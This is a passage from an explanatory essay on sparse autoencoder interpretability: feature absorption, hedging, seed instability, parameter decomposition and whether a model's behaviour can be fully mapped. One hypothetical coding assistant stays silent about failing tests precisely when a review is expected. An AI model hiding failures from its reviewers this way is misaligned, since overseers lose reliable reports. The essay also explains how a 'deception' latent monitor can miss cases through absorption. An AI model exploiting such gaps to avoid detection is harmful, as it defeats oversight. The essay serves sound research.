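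In a small artificial example, absorption occurred even without a perfect hierarchy or constant feature values. The parent latent should have fired at 1 when both the parent and child features were present. When the strength of the parent feature varied a little, the latent fired at only 0.22, and it did not fire at all when the parent feature was weaker than usual. In a test where the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. Absorption can therefore be partial, and it can affect loosely related concepts as well as strict categories.

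### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, where the right answer is easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation at that last word and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the whole activation) for each letter. Then they compared each probe with the Gemma Scope latent that most resembled it. The latents did worse than the probes in every dictionary.

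In one dictionary at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent appeared to be a good detector of words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it fired on all the S-words and nothing else. It fired on most S-words but not on "short", where a latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

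The researchers tested whether the model used this contribution by setting latents to zero and measuring how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. Removing the "short" latent reduced this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect. So on this word, the model got the first letter from information that the dictionary represented with the "short" latent.

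To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate it from ordinary splitting. They trained a probe on a single latent, then added more latents one at a time. Where the "L" feature had split, adding the second latent raised the probe's F1 score by about 0.08. Without a split, each added latent typically raised it by less than 0.01. They treated an increase of more than 0.03 as a sign of splitting and counted all the resulting latents as first-letter latents.

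They then looked for words that the full probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other latent affected the model's answer much more than the rest did and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

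"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries and some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in dictionaries that were wider or had a lower L0, and it varied widely between letters.

These rates are probably too low, because the metric misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so removing a latent at the original word makes little difference. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that nearby values give similar results. The bigger limitation is that they tested only spelling, so we can't assume the same rate for concepts such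 as deception, where the hierarchy is much less clear.

### Why a silent latent proves little

People usually label a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. If these are all about mathematics, "mathematics" is a reasonable label, but they can't show whether the latent fires on all other mathematical texts too. Absorption mostly affects whether a latent fires on every instance of its concept, so the concept may be present even when the latent doesn't fire.

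A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a "deception" latent fires would miss tax fraud if the dictionary also had a tax fraud latent that had absorbed the deception direction. The deception latent would not fire on tax fraud, and the error vector would not reveal the problem, because the reconstruction would still contain the deception direction. Someone who already knew that direction could find it by projecting the reconstruction onto it, but the list of active latents would not include deception.

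The exceptions are also hard to predict. Nothing about the word "short" suggests it would be an exception to "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found such cases by comparing latents with a probe trained on labelled words. For deception, labels are expensive and often disputed, and anyone with enough of them to train a good probe could use that probe as the monitor.

Interventions have a similar problem. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that the model reported by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for a random one. In the best dictionaries this worked fairly well on average, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain this, since switching off a latent that is already inactive has no effect.

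### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary may reduce absorption, but it leads to more hedging. Suppose the dictionary in the mathematics example has only one latent and no penalty or offsets. If the latent points exactly along the mathematics direction f₁, it reconstructs f₁ perfectly but misses algebra, which occurs 10% of the time, so the expected squared error is 0.1.

A latent with the direction 0.92f₁ + 0.38f₂ does better, with an expected squared error of only 0.059. It reconstructs algebra as about 1.21f₁ + 0.50f₂ and other mathematics as 0.85f₁ + 0.35f₂. Both reconstructions are wrong, and the second contains algebra where there is none, but the expected error is lower when both features are partly right than when one is completely right and the other completely wrong. Hedging therefore comes from the reconstruction error itself, unlike absorption, which comes from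 the sparsity penalty.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on artificial data and saw the same effect. When the child feature occurred only with its parent, a stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent this, because adding some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire more often. Hedging also occurred when the two features were only correlated, although a strong enough penalty prevented it when the correlation was positive and weak. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second one's direction.

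To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained SAEs at layer 12 with 128 to 65,536 latents. They then added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent had included components of features that the new latents now represent, its direction should lose those components. The researchers therefore measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, compared with movement along random directions. The effect was much larger in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

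The largest published dictionaries are much wider than any SAE in this experiment and probably have less hedging. But they are unlikely to be free of it, since even very wide dictionaries miss features and most features are correlated with some others.

### Width, L0 and nested dictionaries

No single width is best on every measure. Gao and colleagues found that more latents generally improved their GPT-2 small dictionaries on all of their tests, including one that checks for latents matching features they expected to find. But Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in Gemma Scope's dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. A wider dictionary can therefore contain more of the expected features while its general latents become less reliable. Many of the latents in wider dictionaries are also only more selective versions of existing ones, according to *Attribution-Guided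 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which cites Leask and colleagues (2025) and SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests by Karvonen and colleagues (2025).

Changing L0 helps only partly. In the first-letter experiment, latents in low-L0 dictionaries were usually right when they fired but missed many words, and latents in high-L0 dictionaries did the opposite. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best L0 differed between letters, and for rare letters such as "z" it was the lowest available. A dictionary has a single L0, so it can't suit every concept. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also argues that SAEs learn incorrect features when their L0 is wrong.

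Bussmann and colleagues (2025) proposed Matryoshka SAEs, which change the loss. Each SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. For example, the first 2,000 latents might form the smallest dictionary, the first 8,000 a larger one, and all 32,000 the largest. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, and the total loss is the sum of their losses.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the mathematics latent but not the algebra latent. If the mathematics latent didn't fire on algebra, the smallest dictionary would lose the mathematics direction there altogether, since it can't use the algebra latent. Training therefore favors a mathematics latent that keeps firing on algebra.

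The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is effectively a very narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They got latents that mixed fewer features by adjusting how much each nested dictionary counts towards the loss, but this eliminated neither problem.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that patterns of absorption can be partial minima, where the loss can't be reduced by adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone. Training might get stuck there even if a better solution exists. They propose "feature anchoring", which ties some latents to known directions, and report that it recovers substantially more features in both artificial data and real networks. But it requires knowing some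 features in advance, which makes it less useful for finding dangers nobody has thought of.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell derives conditions that any dictionary must satisfy if it minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty. He assumes an ideal encoder, which always finds the best latent values for the given directions. Under these assumptions, the dictionary can't have one latent that fires whenever a parent feature is active and another that fires whenever its child is active.

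Let θ be the angle between the directions of two latents. The second latent's score is its value minus its average value, divided by the absolute value of the lowest such difference, so the score is −1 whenever the latent is inactive. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie within the range of the second latent's scores while the first is inactive.

If the first latent represents mathematics and the second algebra, the algebra latent is inactive whenever the mathematics latent is, so its only score is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means both latents have the same direction. Separate latents for mathematics and algebra therefore can't be optimal, whatever the angle between them.

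Absorption removes the conflict because the mathematics latent doesn't fire on algebra, so the algebra latent can be active while the mathematics latent is inactive. Suppose it has a value of 1 on 10% of texts and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.1, so its scores are −1 and 9, and −cos θ lies between them for any angle θ. Splitting also satisfies the condition, because it replaces the parent with latents that don't fire together. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower latents covers whatever part of the parent the others don't.

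A similar condition applies to features left in the reconstruction error and explains hedging. If an optimal dictionary has a mathematics latent but no algebra latent, the mathematics latent must include some of the algebra direction, even if the two features are perpendicular.

So we can't infer much about the model from the absence of a general latent. The model may well represent mathematics as a single feature that is active on both algebra and geometry, but an SAE trained with this loss would still tend to split that feature or leave gaps in it.

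Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, using text from the dataset on which the SAE was trained. He found no violations among about 3,700 latents, or 14 million pairs, but he did find some on code and on French and German Wikipedia. For example, a latent that fires occasionally on French loan words in English text fires on much of French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for words such as "as" or "like" is active. People could therefore use the test, which takes little compute, as a warning that a dictionary doesn't suit the text they are applying it to. Passing the test doesn't prove that a dictionary is good, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Dorrell also checked larger groups of latents only by sampling, and the theory leaves out the restrictions that a real encoder imposes.

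The theory also implies that splitting would continue as long as a dictionary kept growing. As with the points on a circle, one latent pointing straight at an activation incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two that add up to it. With enough latents, one optimal solution therefore gives every activation in the training data its own latent. Some of these latents would be redundant, because activations in the same direction from the offset b can share one, and activations within λ/2 of b don't need one.

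## Whether there is a fixed list of features to complete

If latents can go on splitting as a dictionary grows, the dictionary can gain entries without getting any closer to being finished. This is a problem for anyone who would like to say that a dictionary has found, for example, 80% of a model's features. One can write the problem as an argument:

1. A percentage of features found requires a total number of features.
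2. A total requires units that stay the same whichever method one uses to find them.
3. The latents in a dictionary depend on its width, on the random seed that set its starting weights, and on the training objective.
4. So nobody can state such a percentage for a dictionary's latents.

There is good evidence that latents depend on width, seed and objective, although some objectives give much more consistent latents than others. The claim about totals is weaker, because a total can also come from outside the model. The conclusion applies only to dictionaries, so a model might have a definite list of features even if SAEs are a poor way of finding it.

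### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no variations of it), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The chemical elements come close to being a canonical set for ordinary chemistry.

A set can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the only inputs to the model from the first section are four shapes in four colours. A dictionary with one latent for each of the sixteen combinations covers every input, but its latents aren't atomic, because "red triangle" breaks down into "red" and "triangle". The total number of units is sixteen if one counts combinations and eight if one counts shapes and colours. A dictionary containing only "red" and "blue" would have a quarter of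 the shapes and colours but none of the combinations.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE dictionaries are complete by moving latents from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They matched each latent in a wider dictionary to the latent in a narrower one with the most similar decoder direction. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the wider dictionary's latent "novel". Otherwise they called it a "reconstruction latent", meaning it mostly repeats what the narrower dictionary already has.

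Adding a novel latent to the narrower dictionary tends to lower the reconstruction error. Adding a reconstruction latent tends to raise it, because the reconstruction then contains the same information twice. Removing the similar latents from the narrower dictionary at the same time avoids this duplication. Such swaps almost always lower L0, so the extra latents in the wider dictionary seem to serve partly to represent the same information more sparsely.

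The dictionary of 1,536 latents has 657 that are novel compared with the dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar directions in the narrower dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all 657 to the narrower dictionary lowered its squared error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two dictionaries. The other 879 latents in the wider dictionary largely represent information that the narrower one represents with at most 768.

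The number of latents isn't a count of features, because some latents in a wider dictionary are novel and others repeat what a narrower dictionary already captured. The novel latents are still compatible with a fixed list of features that wider dictionaries gradually fill in. Comparing two dictionaries can show that the narrower one is incomplete relative to the wider one, but it can't show whether the widest dictionary is complete, because there is no wider one to compare it with.

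The 10% figure is also hard to interpret because adding latents raises L0, which normally lowers the error anyway. The division into novel and reconstruction latents also depends on a threshold that the researchers chose after exploring the data, and they lowered it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Suppose a latent's direction is an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions that the narrower dictionary already has. Its cosine similarity with each is 0.58, so it would count as novel with the GPT-2 threshold and as a reconstruction latent with the Gemma threshold.

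### Taking latents apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE in place of activations. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from an average of 4 of its 2,304 "meta-latents".

The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilds it from meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These decompositions generally make some sense. Given descriptions of the active meta-latents, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

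The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width trained on GPT-2's activations. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. Many latents in wide dictionaries therefore seem to be combinations of latents from narrow ones, as expected if sparsity favours a single latent for "red triangle" over separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

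The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. This is far more than chance would give, since the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would capture only about 5% of a typical vector's squared length. But the unexplained 45% could be important. "A famous scientist with a connection to Germany" describes Max Planck as well as Einstein. If the rest of the Einstein latent's direction distinguishes him from Planck, the latent contains something that the listed parts don't.

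It is also unclear whether the parts belong to the model's feature or only to the SAE's latent. The capital E looks like feature absorption. GPT-2 could have separate features for Einstein and for words starting with E, and the SAE could have merged them. Also, if related concepts have similar directions, one can describe Einstein's direction as a sum of related ones even if the model doesn't construct it that way. Nothing shows that the meta-latents are atomic either, and "Science and scientists" seems like one that could be split further.

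Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width yields a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they are uncertain whether such canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and did not test very wide dictionaries, but their results give little reason to expect that widening the dictionary alone would produce these units.

### Different seeds

Even at a fixed width, two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries, because training starts from random weights and the loss has many local minima.

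Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the latents one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

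Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The similarities formed two distinct groups, one of close matches and one of latents paired with something fairly unrelated, so most of the unshared latents weren't near misses. At least some of them were meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire. The latent paired with it in the other SAE fires on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

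The share of latents without a match fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight. A power law plus a constant fitted this decline better than a power law alone, as it did for the error curves of wide dictionaries, but nine SAEs are too few to tell where the decline would end.

Leask and colleagues report much better agreement. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Their criterion was easier to meet because it used only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a counterpart. But Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one matching made little difference in their data. They attribute the figures above 90% in earlier work to narrower dictionaries and to ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which also agreed better in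 their own tests.

A later comparison supports the second explanation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

| SAE | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
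|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 0.88 |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 0.89 |

The training objective therefore strongly affects how closely SAEs trained from different seeds agree, even when they have the same width and a similar L0. The most consistent SAE in this comparison also had the worst reconstruction. More training reduced the share of unstable latents in TopK SAEs at first, but that share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

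Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents as they get wider. If the model had a fixed list of N features and each SAE found a random n of them, the shared fraction would be n/N, which grows with width. The finding rules out this simplest version of a fixed list, but not a more realistic one in which every SAE finds the common features and a random selection of the many rare ones. Narrow dictionaries would then mostly agree, and wider ones would overlap less because they would differ in their rare latents. Consistent with this, the unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment fire less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%.

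High agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the latents are the model's features, either. In the coloured shapes example, every run might learn the same sixteen combinations and none of the eight features.

Still, agreement does reflect something about the model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, and very few latents were stable. Automatically written descriptions of these latents could still score well, so stability is a better guide than a high-scoring description to whether a latent reflects anything the model learned.

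### Whether the subspace is the unit

Two SAEs may learn different latents that describe the same region of activation space. Suppose a model stores something in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared.

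Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the disagreement is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each SAE, they found the subspace that best fits the decoder directions of its unstable latents. One SAE's subspace fitted another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own subspace did.

They also reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had random directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features less well. In such experiments, however, the subspaces from different seeds were more similar than chance would predict.

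If the subspace is the right unit, the argument about totals is weaker, since different seeds would be describing the same subspaces in different ways. The days of the week suggest that some features need more than one direction. But the GPT-2 result is much less clear than the artificial one. The unstable latents have an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of an average vector's squared length. Counting features this way would require dividing this large region into separate small subspaces, and the experiment doesn't show how. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't proved that every unstable latent arises this way.

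The disagreement may matter less in practice than the raw percentages suggest. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for how rarely they fire. Descriptions of the unstable latents often mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while those of the stable ones more often mention phrases and broader meanings.

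The researchers also built a more consistent dictionary by pooling latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping those most likely to reappear, and briefly training the result. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method makes the choice of seed less important, but it favors latents that appear in most runs, so a rare feature that appears in only one run in twenty would be among the first removed.

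### Units chosen for a purpose

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They trained simple classifiers that could use only one latent to recognise, for example, the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, and the effect of width on accuracy varied between datasets. When they tried to erase one concept without harming others by removing latents, wider dictionaries generally did worse.

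Some useful percentages can be calculated without canonical units inside the model. If the task supplies the units, it can supply the total as well. Templeton and colleagues could work out what share of the London boroughs had corresponding latents because London has a known list of boroughs that doesn't depend on any SAE. Researchers can do the same with chemical elements, programming languages or a list of known types of fraud. They could also define a total by what the model does instead of by its internal units.

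But such a percentage covers only what is on the list. Finding features for 95% of the known types of fraud doesn't show whether the model has a feature for a type nobody has described. The hope behind enumerative safety was to catch dangers nobody had thought to look for, and a list written in advance can't include those.

People can also use a dictionary to find one feature without knowing how many others there are. If a latent reliably detects a programming error and changing the latent has the expected effect, it is useful even if training with another seed would have produced a different dictionary. The lack of a complete list is a problem when a safety claim depends on a feature being absent.

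### Decomposing the parameters

Activations may be the wrong thing to decompose. They are the results of a model's computation, while its parameters, the numbers in its weight matrices, determine how it computes. The parameters are also finite and fully known. If researchers could divide them into parts that each do a definite job, the number of parts might provide the missing total.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three aims for dividing a model's parameters into parts. The parts should add up to the original parameters, the model should need as few parts as possible on any input, and each part should be as simple as possible. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended this method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, calling their version adversarial parameter decomposition.

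They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a component (the paper calls it a subcomponent). It measures how much of its input lies along the direction v and writes a proportional amount along the direction u. Δ is what the components leave over, and training keeps it small. A second network estimates how necessary each component is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when components are weakened to any level between their estimated necessity and full strength. A component with an estimate of 0 must therefore have little effect on the output whether it is on, off or partly on.

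Nobody can test every combination of settings, so the method tries random ones and also runs an adversary, a search for the settings that change the model's output the most.

This requirement is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose one mechanism in the model produces an output of 1, and a decomposition replaces it with ten narrower components, each intended for a different kind of text. On any text, only one component is marked as necessary, and using it alone gives the right output. But the ten components respond to much the same inputs, so if the adversary turns on the other nine, the output could be close to 10, which the loss penalises. An ordinary SAE has no such penalty, because it never has to work with latents turned on where they aren't needed.

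Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of components available to the method over an eightfold range. The method always used between about 6,500 and 7,000 of them, and the quality of the reconstruction hardly changed. Transcoders for the same model, by contrast, used nearly all the latents they were given at both widths tested. Bushnaq and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that a decomposition can stop growing even when more components are available.

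Even when the count is stable, the items on the list can change, just as a plane always has two dimensions but infinitely many possible pairs of axes. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different seeds and compared each component with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the output directions u and 0.52 for the input directions v. For the complete components uvᵀ, it was only 0.28, though this is well above the 0.01 they measured before training. Ordinary transcoders trained layer by layer scored much higher, averaging 0.81 for their latents, while transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output scored at most 0.44.

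The researchers aren't sure that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Neural networks may be easy to train partly because many different parameter settings work equally well, and there may likewise be many equally good ways to divide one network.

This also weakens another piece of their evidence against splitting. In a 4,000-latent transcoder, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in a 32,000-latent transcoder. The figure for components was only 2.7% between the smallest and largest decompositions. But if components from different runs are generally dissimilar, few will have more than one close match whether or not splitting occurs.

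The count also depends on which components are included and how they are grouped. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 includes components that are active at least once in a million tokens. A threshold based on average necessity gives about 10,000 for the main decomposition. A single mechanism may involve several weight matrices, so counting mechanisms requires grouping components, and the number of groups depends on a setting that the researchers didn't tune carefully. The components also don't account for everything the model does. Using only those with an estimated necessity above zero, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training.

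The most serious weakness is that a stronger adversary can still break the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary weaken each component only as far as the decomposition allowed, which left fully necessary components untouched, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. So components that look unnecessary one at a time can together determine what the model does.

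The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that play no real part in the computation. But they expect much more robustness to be achievable. The requirement that unnecessary components be harmless also discourages splitting, so a stronger adversary during training might force the method to mark more components as necessary or to divide the matrices differently. The number in use could then fall outside the range of 6,500 to 7,000.

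## From features to dispositions, and how many contexts there are

Even a list of features that stayed the same across widths, seeds and training methods would leave out the rules that turn features into responses, so it wouldn't show what the model would do in a context nobody has tried. Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a property that concerns what a thing would do.

### Defining a disposition

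A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treated statements about dispositions as conditionals. Place (1999) explains in *Ryle's Behaviorism* that the "if" part gives the conditions under which we should expect the disposition to show itself, and the "then" part describes what we should expect to see.

Plain conditionals have no degrees, yet one glass can be more fragile than another. For a language model, which assigns probabilities to its outputs, a probability can supply the degree. A disposition then consists of a kind of context C, a kind of output B, and a probability p:

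P(output is of kind B, given that the context is of kind C) = p

For example, a model might refuse 90% of requests for help with picking a lock.

A description of a disposition should state both C and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes words such as "fragile", which leave the conditions and the manifestation unstated, from explicit descriptions such as "disposed to break when struck". It is hard to say whether a house of cards is fragile, because it collapses without breaking. Words such as "honest" and "harmless" are hard to apply to language models for the same reason.

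The value of p also depends on how often each context of kind C occurs. Suppose two models each receive the same request in 1,000 equally common phrasings. One model complies with every phrasing 1% of the time, while the other always complies with ten phrasings and never with the rest. Both have p = 0.01, but a user who finds one of the ten phrasings can get help from the second model every time. A narrower C would reveal the difference.

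Philosophers also discuss masked dispositions. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Some philosophers reply that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. This reply works well for a system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a user's message), which is part of the context. A model can refuse a request under one system prompt and comply with it under another, and these are two dispositions.

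A filter that blocks replies after the model has written them isn't part of the model's context. It masks the model's disposition without changing it. Testing the finished product therefore doesn't show what the model would do without the filter.

Many dispositions can appear in more than one way. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* gives the example of a bank account. The bank is disposed to honour payments up to a certain amount, charge for the current state of the account, dispense cash, and so on. Together these form "an indefinitely large system of interlocked if-thens". Deceptiveness in a model would be similar. It might involve a false statement in one context and a hidden change to a file in another, so a test for false statements could miss it.

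A model's dispositional repertoire is the set of all its dispositions. The function that gives the probability of every output in every complete context determines the whole repertoire.

### The same features with opposite responses

Features are variables, and a disposition is a rule over those variables. The two models in the first section that treated a self-described doctor differently shared their features only up to layer 20. But two models can share every feature, including those for the responses themselves, and still do opposite things. For example, two coding assistants might both have features for "the tests fail", "someone will review this change", "report the failure" and "stay silent". When the tests fail, the first assistant reports the failure if someone will review the change and otherwise stays silent. The second stays silent if someone will review the change, leaving the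 reviewer to find the failure, and otherwise reports it.

Each additional feature squares the number of possible rules. If n features are each on or off, they have 2^n combinations. A rule assigns a yes or no to every combination, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. Two features allow 16 rules, five allow about 4.3 billion, and ten allow about 10^308.

Researchers could try to find the actual rules by observing the model. Attribution graphs help, but each one covers a single prompt and leaves out part of the rule because it freezes attention. Reading the rules off the weights would be better, since the weights are the same in every context.

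### Interference weights

To find how one feature directly affects another, researchers can multiply the direction the first feature writes to by any weight matrices in between, then take the dot product with the direction the second feature reads from. The result is a single number called a virtual weight. However, superposition produces large virtual weights between unrelated features.

A small network that must copy five features through two numbers shows how this happens. It can place the five directions 72 degrees apart in a plane. If W is the matrix of these directions, the network computes

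y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. But the entries of WᵀW are the cosines of the angles between the feature directions, so each feature also has a weight of 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. Five of the 25 weights copy each feature to itself, and the other 20 are side effects of having fewer dimensions than features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such side effects interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

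With a bias b of −0.31, the network works when only one feature is active: that feature comes out at 0.69 and the others at zero. When two features 144 degrees apart are both active with a value of 1, each receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so the ReLU sets both to zero. The feature between them receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 and comes out positive, although it was absent from the input. If this combination is rare, correcting the mistake would hardly lower the training loss.

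Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem of interference. In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size. They could identify interference weights by removing each weight and checking whether the loss rose, but this is impractical for large models. They worry that dictionaries may eventually need billions of features, and a billion features would have 10^18 virtual weights between them. They call their note preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in its claims.

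Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on text. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and computed the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After reading as far as "IN", the model should predict "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output increases the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can therefore only make the model's predictions worse on that data. Other paths usually outweigh it, and its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from the same token.

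Ranking weights by their effect on the output works better than ranking them by size. Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% with the least effect while raising the loss by only about 0.01. But this didn't leave a short list of rules. In a random sample, 48% of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the helpful weights' total benefit would take 2.4% of all the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better set of features would allow a shorter description.

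Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, since these weights don't help the model, but they aren't fully convinced. One reason for doubt is a hypothesis they mention, that interference weights help cause adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes). If so, a description without interference weights could be accurate on ordinary text but fail on those inputs.

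### How many contexts there are

If researchers can't read the rules off the weights, they can't record the model's response in every context instead, because there are too many contexts. A model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has 256,000^1,024, or about 10^5538, possible inputs of 1,024 tokens. Ten trillion tokens of training text contain at most 10^13 different passages of that length.

Most possible inputs are gibberish, but excluding them doesn't help much. If only ten of the 256,000 tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 10^1024 plausible inputs. Ignoring gibberish is also unsafe, because attackers can use it.

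Describing contexts by their active latents leaves fewer to test, but still far too many. There are about 10^235 ways to choose 50 active latents from a dictionary of a million, even ignoring how strongly each one fires. Most of these combinations probably never occur, but nobody could test even a tiny fraction of them.

A map of the repertoire needn't list every context. There are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, for example, but a short rule gives the sum of every pair. The number of contexts would make the repertoire impossible to map only if the model's responses to them were largely unrelated.

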